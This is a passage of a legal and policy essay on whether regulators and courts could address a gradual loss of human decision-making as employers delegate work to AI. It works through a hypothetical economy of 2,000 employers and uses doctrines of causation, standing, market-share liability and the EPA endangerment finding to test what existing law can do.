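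These rules resemble a speed limit, which controls how fast each car travels but not how many cars use the road. They could still slow delegation by making it more expensive. If oversight costs cut the yearly handover in the employers example from 10% to 8% of the remaining decisions, people would make about 43% of decisions after ten years, compared with 35% without the rules. Their share would drop below half in the ninth year instead of the seventh. The two extra years could be valuable to a legislature that used them, but people's share of decisions would keep falling.

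### What each enforcement tool needs

A regulator's options also depend on its enforcement tools, most of which require proof of a breach or a danger. The table lists the usual requirements, though details differ between statutes.

| Tool | What the regulator needs first | What it could require in the employers example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A breach of a rule or an earlier order | Nothing, because nobody has broken a rule |
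| Injunction | A breach, or good reason to expect one | Nothing without a new legal duty |
| Recall | A defective, unlawful or dangerous product | Little, because the software works as intended |
| Licence condition | An activity that needs a licence, and a condition that serves the licensing law's purpose | A bank or airline might have to keep staff who can run essential services without AI |
| Consent order | The firm's agreement, usually under threat of a case | A vendor might agree to return customers' records in a usable form |
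| Information demand | Legal authority and a relevant question | Employers might have to list the decisions they delegate, and vendors to describe how customers use their systems |

Article 82 of the AI Act comes closer to covering the example than an ordinary recall power does. It lets a national authority require corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". That last phrase is broad, but the authority must still find that a particular high-risk system presents the risk. In the example, the risk comes from the combined use of many systems, most of which are probably not high-risk.

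Licence conditions could do more, but only in some sectors. Most employers need no licence to use AI. Banks and airlines, which the FTC Act excludes, need permission to operate, which gives their regulators a stronger tool. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support their critical or important functions. A bank that takes this duty seriously has to plan how it would operate without an AI vendor that supports those functions.

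An agency needs the least proof when it demands information. US law lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships, without alleging that any of them had broken the law. The US Supreme Court held in *Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate just to check that nobody is breaking the law, as long as its demand is within its authority, not too indefinite and reasonably relevant.

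But the FTC's power to demand special reports also excludes banks and common carriers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more parties. The FTC could therefore question the three vendors much more quickly than the 2,000 employers.

It would be more useful to ask an employer who could still do each task without the software, when they last did it, and how long the employer would need to take the task back than to ask what share of its decisions it has delegated. The employer may not know that share, which is a poor measure of influence anyway. The answers would not return any decisions to people, but they could show a legislature whether delegation was becoming hard to reverse, which tools triggered only by a breach would not reveal.

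### Orders to an employer or a vendor

Suppose a legislature removed the legal obstacles and let a regulator order one employer to return all its delegated decisions to people. If the regulator did so after ten years, people's share of all decisions in the economy would rise from 34.87% to 34.90%. The employer would bear costs that its competitors escaped, and it could reasonably ask why the regulator had chosen it when they had all behaved the same way.

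The regulator could instead require every employer to leave, say, half of its decisions to people. This would spread the burden more fairly, but the order would have to define what counts as a decision. An employer could meet the quota by asking staff to approve thousands of trivial requests while software decided which factories to close. To prevent this, the regulator would have to rank decisions by importance in every kind of business.

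An order to preserve the ability to take decisions back from AI seems more practical. It might require an employer to name staff who can perform each essential task, keep records those staff can use without the vendor's software, and run the task without AI for a few days each year. An inspector could check all of this. The order would not stop people's share of decisions from falling, but it would directly address the loss of skills that makes delegation hard to reverse. It would also cost money every year, so employers would have good reason to resist it unless their competitors faced the same duty.

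The vendors look like better targets for an order because just three of them supply every employer. Restricting only one vendor's sales would achieve little, since its customers could switch to the other two. An order to all three could require them to keep a manual mode in their software, report in general terms what customers use it for, and let customers export their records. Vendors control all of these things, and a regulator could check them without visiting 2,000 workplaces.

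Vendors are much less suitable for enforcing a limit on delegation. A vendor may see that a customer's software has approved 500 requests without knowing whether they were for stationery or for surgery, or whether a manager checked them afterwards. To find out, it would have to monitor its customers' business closely, which would raise confidentiality problems. It would also have to refuse service to customers that had reached their limit. Three private companies would then decide how much each employer could delegate, which would give them more influence over the economy.

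The number of vendors also matters. The example has three for simplicity, but an employer might build its own system or download a publicly released model. Strict duties on the three vendors would make those alternatives more attractive. If many employers chose them, the regulator would again have to oversee thousands of employers, and the vendors' reports would cover a shrinking share of the economy.

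## The causal chain: proving that one party made a difference

Even when the harm is recognised and the statute covers the party, a regulator or court usually has to establish that the party's conduct caused the harm. Under the standard but-for test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, a heater's faulty wiring caused a house fire if the fire would not have started with sound wiring. Courts then exclude harms too remote from the conduct, a limit that American lawyers call proximate cause.

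### One employer among 2,000

In the employers example, if one employer had handed over nothing, people's share of decisions after ten years would be 34.90% instead of 34.87%. Each of the 2,000 employers could therefore truthfully say that almost all of the loss would have happened without it.

The result of the but-for test depends on how a statute describes the harm. If the harm is the exact fall to 34.87%, every employer is a but-for cause, but only of about three hundredths of a percentage point, which is hard to call serious. If the harm is that people no longer make most decisions, it is serious, but no single employer caused it, because at least 465 employers would have had to hand over no decisions to keep people's share above half after ten years.

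Lawyers call an outcome overdetermined when it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. In the standard example, two separately lit fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the destruction, which is absurd. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a solution in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright refined it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under Wright's version, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each fire is a cause because it forms a sufficient set with dry timber and the lack of a fire brigade, and the rest of that set would not have burned the house down without it.

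In the employers example, 1,536 employers delegating for ten years are just enough to push people's share below half. Without any one of them, the other 1,535 would leave it slightly above half. Each of the 2,000 employers belongs to many such sets, so under Wright's test each is a cause of the lost majority.

This test describes what happened better, but it doesn't much help a regulator choose which employers to issue orders to. All 2,000 employers count equally as causes. An employer that delegated a little in the first year and then stopped could count too, if some set of employers falls just short without it. The test also leaves open whether any of them did something wrong.

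Each of the three vendors can likewise say that it made no difference, because its customers could have gone to one of the other two. But the employers could not have delegated so much without any vendors.

### When the evidence is statistical

Researchers may establish from statistics that a chemical causes a disease without being able to tell which patients became ill because of it. Yet, as Lin notes, a person who sues over a toxic substance must show harm resulting from exposure.

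Courts often fill this gap with relative risk (RR), the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. If RR is 3, one of every three cases among exposed people would have been expected anyway and two are extra. The probability that exposure caused a given case is therefore commonly estimated as (RR − 1)/RR, which here is two thirds. Claimants in civil cases usually have to show that their version is more likely than not, and the formula gives a result above 50% only if RR is above 2. In 1995, a US federal appeals court applied this threshold to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, requiring families to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

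The study of Turkish shoemakers in the Benzene case falls just above this line. Its 13 cases against a normal 6 give an RR of about 2.2 and a probability of 54%. With 11 cases the probability would have been 45%, and a shoemaker who relied on the statistics alone would have lost.

Suppose that pollution from one factory raises the number of cases of a disease in a region from an expected 1,000 to 1,300. RR is 1.3, so the probability that the factory caused any one patient's disease is 300 in 1,300, or 23%, and every patient who sues will lose. At $100,000 a case, the factory has done $30 million of damage and pays nothing. If the number of cases had risen to 2,100, the probability would be 52% for each patient. All of them could win, and the factory would also pay for the 1,000 cases that were expected anyway.

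A regulator often has an easier task than a claimant, because it can act on the 300 extra cases without knowing which patients they are. OSHA's "significant risk" test, for example, does not require the agency to show what caused any one worker's illness.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued from the late 1980s that the formula itself confuses extra cases with cases to which the exposure contributed. Suppose a man would have developed a cancer at 65 and exposure brings it on at 50. If researchers count cases over a lifetime, he is one of the 1,000 they expected anyway, so the formula doesn't count him as harmed, even though he lost fifteen healthy years. The pollution could in principle have hastened all 1,300 cases, so if it protected nobody, the true probability could be anywhere between 23% and 100%. In *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and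 Doubling Dose* (1999), Greenland described the courts' use of the formula as a methodological error that had become a social problem.

The objection is sound, so an RR below 2 doesn't prove that exposure probably played no part. But the objection is of limited help to claimants, because narrowing the range requires knowing how the exposure produces the disease, and the parties often don't know that.

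A gradual loss of influence would be even harder to prove statistically. Calculating relative risk requires a comparison group, but in the employers example every employer delegates at the same pace. Researchers would have to compare the economy with its own past, when much else was different, or with another country. If some employers started years later than others, researchers could compare the two groups, but only if someone had collected the data before the late starters caught up.

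Greenland's point about timing also applies here. An employer that brought forward its staff's loss of skills by five years would give a legislature five years less to respond, even if, as the employer might argue, the staff would have lost those skills eventually.

### Liability by market share

In a few areas, courts and legislatures have accepted less than proof that a particular party made the difference. The best-known American example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that drug companies sold from the 1940s to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least ten or twelve years after exposure. By then they usually couldn't find out who had made their mothers' pills. About 200 companies had made DES, all to the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock.

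Judith Sindell, one of these daughters, sued eleven drug companies, five of which were still involved when the Supreme Court of California decided her appeal. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Mosk (1980) explained why the majority let her case go ahead.

The court first considered three existing ways round the but-for test and found that none of them fitted:

- In a 1948 case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and one of them had hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. But both hunters were in court, whereas the maker of the pills that Sindell's mother took might not be among the five companies.
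- People who carry out a common plan can be liable for what any of them does. Sindell pointed out that the companies had relied on one another's tests and marketing. The court replied that imitation of this kind is common in industry and does not amount to a plan.
- A federal court had allowed a claim against six makers of blasting caps, almost the entire US industry, for following a shared but inadequate safety standard. That court had warned against treating an industry of countless small producers in the same way.

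The court's replies on common plans and shared standards would also protect the 2,000 employers, because they copy their competitors without any agreement and far outnumber the makers of blasting caps.

The majority then created a rule based on market share. If a claimant sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken, each pays a part of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born. If a court awarded $1 million, a company with 20% of sales would pay $200,000. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the damage its own pills had done.

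Sindell still had to prove that DES had injured her and that the companies were legally at fault for selling it. The rule excused her only from showing which company had made the pills. Three of the seven justices dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even when it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the injury.

The rule has lasted in California, but two later opinions by Mosk kept it narrow. In 1985 the court held that 10% of national sales was not a substantial share. In 1988 it confirmed that each company owes only its own share, even if the claimant then recovers less than her full damages. New York adopted a version of the rule in 1989, and Illinois rejected it in 1990. Courts have mostly refused to apply it to products such as asbestos, where the danger varies from one maker's product to another's.

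Market-share liability doesn't fit the employers example, even though a court could easily calculate each employer's share as one part in 2,000. It addresses uncertainty about which wrongdoer injured a particular person, and in the example everyone knows who delegated what and no one did anything wrong.

### Contribution to a total: vehicles and the climate

The US Clean Air Act has a looser causal requirement for vehicle pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set emission standards for classes of new vehicles that, in its judgment, "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. A contribution is enough, and EPA can assess it for a whole class of vehicles instead of one manufacturer. California's SB 53 also refers to contribution, but the model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

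In 1999 a group of 19 organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). EPA argued that these vehicles added too little to global warming for Massachusetts to blame harm to the state on the agency's refusal to regulate them. It also argued that growing emissions from countries such as China and India would probably cancel out any reduction.

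Five justices rejected this argument. They reasoned that governments rarely solve a huge problem in one step, and that most challenges to regulators would fail if a step's small size were enough to protect it from challenge. The contribution was not small either. US transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and if it had been a country, only the European Union and China would have emitted more. Reducing its emissions would slow the global increase, whatever other countries did.

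This reasoning settled only whether Massachusetts could bring the case. The state still had to show a concrete injury of its own, the loss of coastal land to the rising sea. The Court also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, but EPA still had to decide whether they endangered anyone.

In its 2009 endangerment finding, EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from US vehicles contribute to their concentration. Those vehicles accounted for 4.3% of annual global emissions. EPA conceded that it would usually expect a source's share to be larger for local or regional pollution. But it reasoned that if every country and industry could excuse itself because its share was small, nobody would act, so all contributors had to "do their part". On this basis it set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from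 model year 2012 onwards.

This is the closest existing model for the employers example, in which employers as a class account for all of the economy's decisions although one employer accounts for only 0.05%. A statute with similar wording would let a regulator show that employers as a class contribute to the loss without showing that any one of them made a difference. The regulator would still have to show that the loss endangers something the statute protects. In 2009 EPA could rely on decades of measurements and climate research, but there is no comparable evidence on human influence.

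The finding stood for just over sixteen years. EPA announced in March 2025 that it intended to repeal the finding and published a proposal that August, according to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), also repealed the vehicle standards and took effect on 20 April 2026.

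EPA based the repeal on legal arguments, not on a new scientific finding about climate change. It argued that the Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and that Congress had not clearly authorised it to decide such a major question. It also read the ordinary limits of proximate cause into the words "cause" and "contribute". On this reading, the chain from an exhaust pipe through global temperatures to someone's health has too many uncertain links.

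EPA also argued that the standards were futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles, old and new, would reduce warming by about 0.013 °C by 2050 and 0.037 °C by 2100. It called these effects *de minimis*, meaning too small for the law to consider, and noted that temperature measurements had varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025.

The futility argument applies the but-for test again, this time to a whole class of polluters, and it has the same weakness. If 27 sources each added 0.037 °C, together they would add about 1 °C, yet a regulator that assessed each one separately could dismiss all 27. An effect can be real even when it is too small to detect on its own amid variation in measurements.

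EPA argues more persuasively that the 2009 reasoning lacks a clear limit. Vehicles also emit water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the same reasoning might require EPA to regulate it. EPA also notes that Congress wrote specific rules when it wanted action on the thinning of the ozone layer, a global problem. A statute about human influence would face the same objection about limits, since almost every organisation contributes in some way to how decisions are made. Its drafters would need to specify a minimum contribution, or the kinds of decision that count.

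The courts have not yet decided whether the repeal is lawful. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes two challenges in the federal appeals court in Washington, one by 17 health and environmental organisations and one by a coalition that includes 24 states. In April 2026, 16 groups also asked EPA to reconsider, disputing its claim that the standards were futile. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups sued in June over the procedure EPA had followed.

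Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the appeals court decided in April to deal with preliminary motions before scheduling arguments on the substance. By mid-August, the court had neither ruled on those motions nor set a schedule, a delay the website Watts Up With That? complained about in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both Menton and the website oppose the endangerment finding.

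The case may well reach the Supreme Court. In *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, Nilsen (2026) notes that all five justices in the 2007 majority have left, while three of the four dissenters remain. Legal experts told her that if the Court sides with EPA, only Congress could restore the agency's power to regulate climate pollution.

### Presumptions in EU liability law

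The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets courts presume a causal link in some cases. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries have until that date to write it into national law.

An injured person must normally prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 eases this burden. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect.

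A broader presumption deals with technical complexity. Suppose an AI system that controls a home's heating lets the boiler overheat, and the house burns down. The owner may be unable to show how the model reached its decision. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the owner need only show that the defect, the link or both are likely. The court must then presume what the owner could not prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

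These rules address one difficulty identified in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: victims struggle to trace harm to a specific design choice. Whether the rules work in practice is unknown, because no court can apply them to a product until December. They would not help in the employers example. The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover a smaller share in decisions, and the vendors' software is not defective.

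In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people whose claims fell outside product liability, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system. The claimant would have had to show that a provider or user of the system had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage. If the breach was also reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did, and the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

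In February 2025 the Commission announced that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal and would withdraw it, which it did later that year. People who bring fault-based claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's own rules of proof. Even if the proposal had passed, nobody could have used it against the 2,000 employers, because the presumption would have applied only after a claimant had shown that someone breached a duty.

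## Why courts and legislatures hold to these requirements

Existing law can do little about the 2,000 employers, because they have broken no rule and none of them made a difference on its own. Many lawyers and economists think the law should work this way, because the need to show a harm, a responsible party and a causal link protects everyone a regulator might pursue. Judges have developed several doctrines with a similar effect, and some of these bind legislatures too.

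### The case for the requirements

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, argues against writing new statutes for each new technology. In Dickinson's view, general rules about fraud, negligence, property and contract already cover most of what people fear from AI, because they concern what one person did to another, not the tool they used. Taking someone's property is wrong whether the thief uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Similarly, ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Under American defamation law, the developer's liability would depend on whether it had designed the system badly or had kept publishing the statement after learning that it was false.

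Settled rules let people know in advance what the law forbids. An employer can find out what counts as fraud or a defective machine, but not what counts as too much delegation, because nobody has decided how many decisions people should make. If a regulator fined the employer in the eighth year for purchases that were lawful and ordinary in the first, the employer would have had no chance to comply.

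The requirements also restrain officials. No agency can pursue every breach of the law, and Dickinson fears that officials will choose their targets for political reasons or for publicity. He cites complaints that the US tax authority singled out conservative groups under President Obama, and that the Education Department investigated elite universities for political reasons under President Trump. Suppose a statute banned any "undue loss of human influence", all 2,000 employers it covered were equally in breach, and the regulator could bring only 20 cases a year. Officials could then punish critics and spare friends while pursuing only employers that had broken the law.

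A causal requirement puts burdens on those who can change the outcome. In accidents with partly self-driving cars, Dickinson would hold makers responsible for defects and drivers responsible for careless use. Injured people whom nobody had wronged would rely on private insurance. An order to just one of the 2,000 employers, by contrast, would burden a firm that can't change the outcome.

Defenders of the requirements also worry that legislators will block useful technology to prevent harms that never come. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among countless people and no central authority can collect it. Researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century without settling whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, and Dickinson doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI. Legislators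 also depend on large firms for technical advice, and those firms can steer them towards rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things without asking first. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, Thierer (2020) argues that those who want to slow a technology should have to show that its harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life and limb. Even then, he warns, the proposed remedy may not work or may cost too much. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he objected to European-style rules that treat developers as "guilty until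 proven innocent". He said states can use their general laws against real harms after they occur, but accepted that Congress might consider new transparency requirements or liability rules for AI.

The points about notice and selective enforcement are strong against a vague power to punish, but much weaker against a precise duty that applies to everyone, such as keeping staff who can run essential tasks without software. They are also in tension with Dickinson's preference for broad standards, like reasonableness, over detailed rules. Broad standards adapt better to new facts, but they give less notice and leave officials and judges more choice. Dickinson himself observes that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on "unreasonable" speed.

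Waiting for harm makes sense only if the law can still do something afterwards. Thierer's list includes irreversible harm and joins its items with "or", so irreversible harm alone is enough, and a slow loss could qualify if people could not undo it. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view more briefly as requiring a "concrete, near-term threat", which would exclude most slow losses. Either version would require evidence, and irreversibility is the least certain step in the argument for gradual disempowerment.

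Dickinson argues that industry lobbying succeeds in legislatures because each firm has a lot at stake and each voter only a little. For the same reason, few people would campaign against a loss spread thinly over everyone.

His general rules also apply only to wrongs. He concedes that fault and causation can be hard to establish when an opaque AI system causes an accident, and he suggests several options, including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and leaving the law as it is. None of these would affect employers who haven't injured anyone. That is a gap in the law only if the loss of influence is a harm, which is a question for legislators more than for judges.

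### Standing in US federal courts

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, the right to bring a case. The Constitution gives these courts power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as requiring an injury to the plaintiff.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. Two members of the group had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of endangered animals, and they hoped to return some day. The Court ruled that these plans were too vague to support a lawsuit. A claimant must show a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, is fairly traceable to the conduct in question, and would probably be remedied by a favorable ruling. These conditions closely resemble what regulators must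 usually prove. The statute allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not turn the public's shared interest in lawful government into every citizen's right to sue.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) extended this reasoning to claims for damages against a private company. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages for this. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not passed on the false information about them, even though it had handled their files just as carelessly. Five of the nine justices held that a risk of future harm does not on its own support a claim for damages, though it can support a request for a court order to prevent the harm if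 the risk is imminent and substantial.

Beske (2026) argues in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* that *TransUnion* removes a tool Congress had used for decades to prevent harm. Her main example is a 2003 law against identity theft, which bars shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt. The FTC can enforce the law but rarely learns of a breach, because customers keep the receipts or throw them away. Congress therefore let customers claim up to $1,000 for a receipt that broke the rule. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every court has rejected these claims because the customer has faced only a risk of harm.

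Judges also now compare an injury created by statute with those that courts traditionally recognised. In one case, a debt collector identified itself as "NPAS" instead of "NPAS, Inc.", and the man it was calling replied to the wrong company. An appeals court decided that the messages had not invaded his privacy and ruled that he could not sue. Beske accepts that this was a minor breach, but points out that the same reasoning would have defeated the man's claim if the collector had lied about his legal rights. Yet several appeals courts have held that one unwanted text message is enough to sue over, because it resembles a traditional invasion of privacy.

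In his majority opinion in *TransUnion*, Justice Kavanaugh gave the example of a reckless motorist who gets home without hitting another driver, who would then have reason to celebrate rather than sue. Beske replies that this driver knows at once that nothing happened, whereas a worker exposed to benzene may wait decades to find out. A gradual loss of influence is more like benzene exposure, because by the time the injury is clear, it may be too late for a remedy.

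Her criticism is persuasive about private claims, but the ruling leaves most regulators' powers alone. A federal agency can enforce a statute without having been injured itself, and Congress can still limit workers' exposure to benzene. The workplace safety law never let workers sue their employers for breaching its standards, so in that area the ruling closed off an option Congress had not used. Courts in some states, including California and Massachusetts, still hear claims that federal courts refuse, though Beske finds that more states are moving towards the federal rule.

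The majority also wrote that without a need for concrete harm, Congress could let "virtually any citizen" sue over almost any breach of federal law. Private claimants do not answer to voters for the cases they choose to bring. Defenders of the three requirements would recognise this concern.

Suppose Congress required every employer in the invented economy to keep staff who could do its essential tasks without AI, and promised $1,000 to any worker whose employer failed to do so. A federal court would probably reject the worker's claim because the worker would have faced only a risk of harm. A government inspector could still enforce the same duty.

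### Standing in Europe

EU law lets people and companies ask the EU courts to annul an act addressed to them. For most other acts, they must show that the act concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice set a strict test for individual concern in *Plaumann* (1963), in which a German importer challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on clementines. Under that test, a decision addressed to someone else must affect claimants because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The importer lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

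Under the individual concern test, the more people an EU act affects, the harder it is for any one of them to challenge it. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a case by families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji, who argued that the EU's climate target for 2030 was too weak. Climate change affected each family differently, but the Court held that this did not distinguish them individually. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 dropped the individual concern requirement for some lesser acts, but not for legislation. People can also challenge an EU act indirectly, by asking a national court to refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice.

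The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, took a different approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change and so exposing them to dangerous heatwaves. Four women also complained individually. The court held that an individual must show intense personal exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection, and that none of the four had.

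But the court let the association sue. Such an association must be lawfully established, have the defence of people's human rights against climate change as part of its purpose, and genuinely represent those people. The association did not have to show that any member could have sued alone. The court reasoned that collective action may be one of the only ways for people to defend themselves against a threat so widely shared. The court also did not require proof that the harm would not have happened without Switzerland's failings. It required only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

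The court ruled for the association, finding that gaps in Switzerland's climate rules, including the lack of a carbon budget or similar limit on emissions, breached the right to respect for private and family life. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country did not need to do more in response to the ruling.

In the employers example, an association could likewise represent managers, workers and customers better than any one of them could represent the others. But the court confined its special rule on associations to climate change, and it had extensive scientific evidence that heat endangers older people's lives and health. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which contains no right to a share in economic decisions.

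### Stretching an old statute

Two recent US Supreme Court decisions make it much harder for a regulator to avoid the need for new legislation by reading its existing mandate broadly.

In 2015 EPA used a Clean Air Act provision about the "best system of emission reduction" to set limits on power plants' carbon emissions, based on an assumed shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six of the nine justices held that the provision did not give EPA this power. They applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute, to decide a matter of great economic and political significance. They were suspicious of EPA's claim because it found a sweeping new power in an old and rarely used provision, and because Congress had considered and rejected similar schemes.

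The majority wanted elected legislators to make decisions this important. Justice Kagan, dissenting, replied that Congress writes broad mandates deliberately, because it knows it can't foresee every problem. The disagreement matters most for new technologies, because old statutes almost never address them clearly. EPA relied on this doctrine when it repealed its endangerment finding.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed how courts resolve ordinary disputes about what a statute means. Herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. In deciding the case, the Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves, though they may find the agency's view persuasive, and they still defer to many of its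 factual findings. When Congress has expressly left a choice to the agency, judges must respect that too.

If the FTC read "substantial injury" to include a loss of influence over decisions, it would have to convince a court that this was the best reading, not just a reasonable one. OSHA would face the same test if it treated unused skills as lost "functional capacity". Opponents would also invoke the major questions doctrine, because either reading could affect nearly every employer, and both readings would probably fail.

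### An uneven right to go to court

These doctrines help the firms that a rule binds more than the people it would protect. A firm that must spend money to comply has an obvious injury. The Court said in *Lujan* that such a party can ordinarily sue with little doubt about its standing, but that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone who wants the government to regulate somebody else. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously held that doctors opposed to abortion could not challenge looser rules on an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used.

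Firms also often have plenty of time to sue. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees, because the six-year time limit began only when the rule first injured the truck stop.

Someone who objects to the absence of a rule has far fewer options. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2004 the Court held that judges can order an agency to take an overdue action only if it is a specific step that the law requires. Courts can review an agency's refusal to write a rule, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but only narrowly. In the EU, a private party can challenge an institution's failure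 to act only if the institution should have addressed a binding act to that party.

Any of the 2,000 employers could therefore challenge a limit on delegation as soon as it took effect, but perhaps nobody could challenge the regulator for doing nothing for ten years. This difference may also influence what officials propose, because a strict rule is likely to bring a lawsuit and inaction usually is not. The insurer MetLife, for example, sued to overturn its designation as important to the financial system.

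The difference has a justification. An order backed by penalties coerces someone, so that person needs a way to contest it. If anybody could sue over inaction, judges would decide how agencies spend their budgets. Once a rule exists, beneficiaries who would suffer a concrete loss from its repeal can also go to court, as states and health groups have done over the endangerment finding. The justification is weakest when a harm affects everyone to a similar degree, because no one has a distinct injury to bring to court.

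### What a new statute could change

Legislatures could remove most of the obstacles in the employers example by ordinary legislation. "Substantial injury", "significant risk" and "single incident" all come from statutes or from courts' readings of them. Constitutions and treaties mainly limit whom legislatures can allow to sue and how legislatures can punish people. A new statute could not fine employers for purchases they made before it took effect, and a penalty for undefined "undue" delegation might well be too vague to survive a challenge.

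Congress cannot abolish the injury requirement in federal courts, but it can give enforcement power to an agency or leave claims to state courts that will hear them. The legal scholar Jonathan Siegel, whom Beske cites, proposes getting round *TransUnion* by letting private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. They would rely on the government's injury instead of their own. The idea is old, but in 2023 three Supreme Court justices noted substantial arguments that such suits are unconstitutional. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that Congress can also "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that courts had not recognised before. *TransUnion* leaves Congress less room to do this, but does not rule it out.

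The EU legislature can't change the *Plaumann* test, because the test interprets a treaty that only the member states can amend. But in 2021 it expanded a procedure that partly avoids the test in environmental law. Qualified environmental organisations can ask an EU institution to review its own non-legislative act or its failure to adopt one. So can groups of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states, with the help of an organisation or a lawyer. The institution must reply, and whoever made the request can challenge the reply in court because it is addressed to them. A similar procedure for AI would let associations question a regulator's inaction without each member having to show a distinct injury.

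The major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* leave Congress more freedom, because clear wording can satisfy both. A statute could name the sectors it covers, state that its purpose is to preserve people's ability to take over from AI, and expressly leave the choice of standards to an agency. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a broadly worded programme of telephone and internet subsidies. If the new statute also required the agency to issue its first standards by a fixed date, a court could correct a failure to meet that date, provided that someone had standing to sue.

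## How the law treats loss of political influence as a harm

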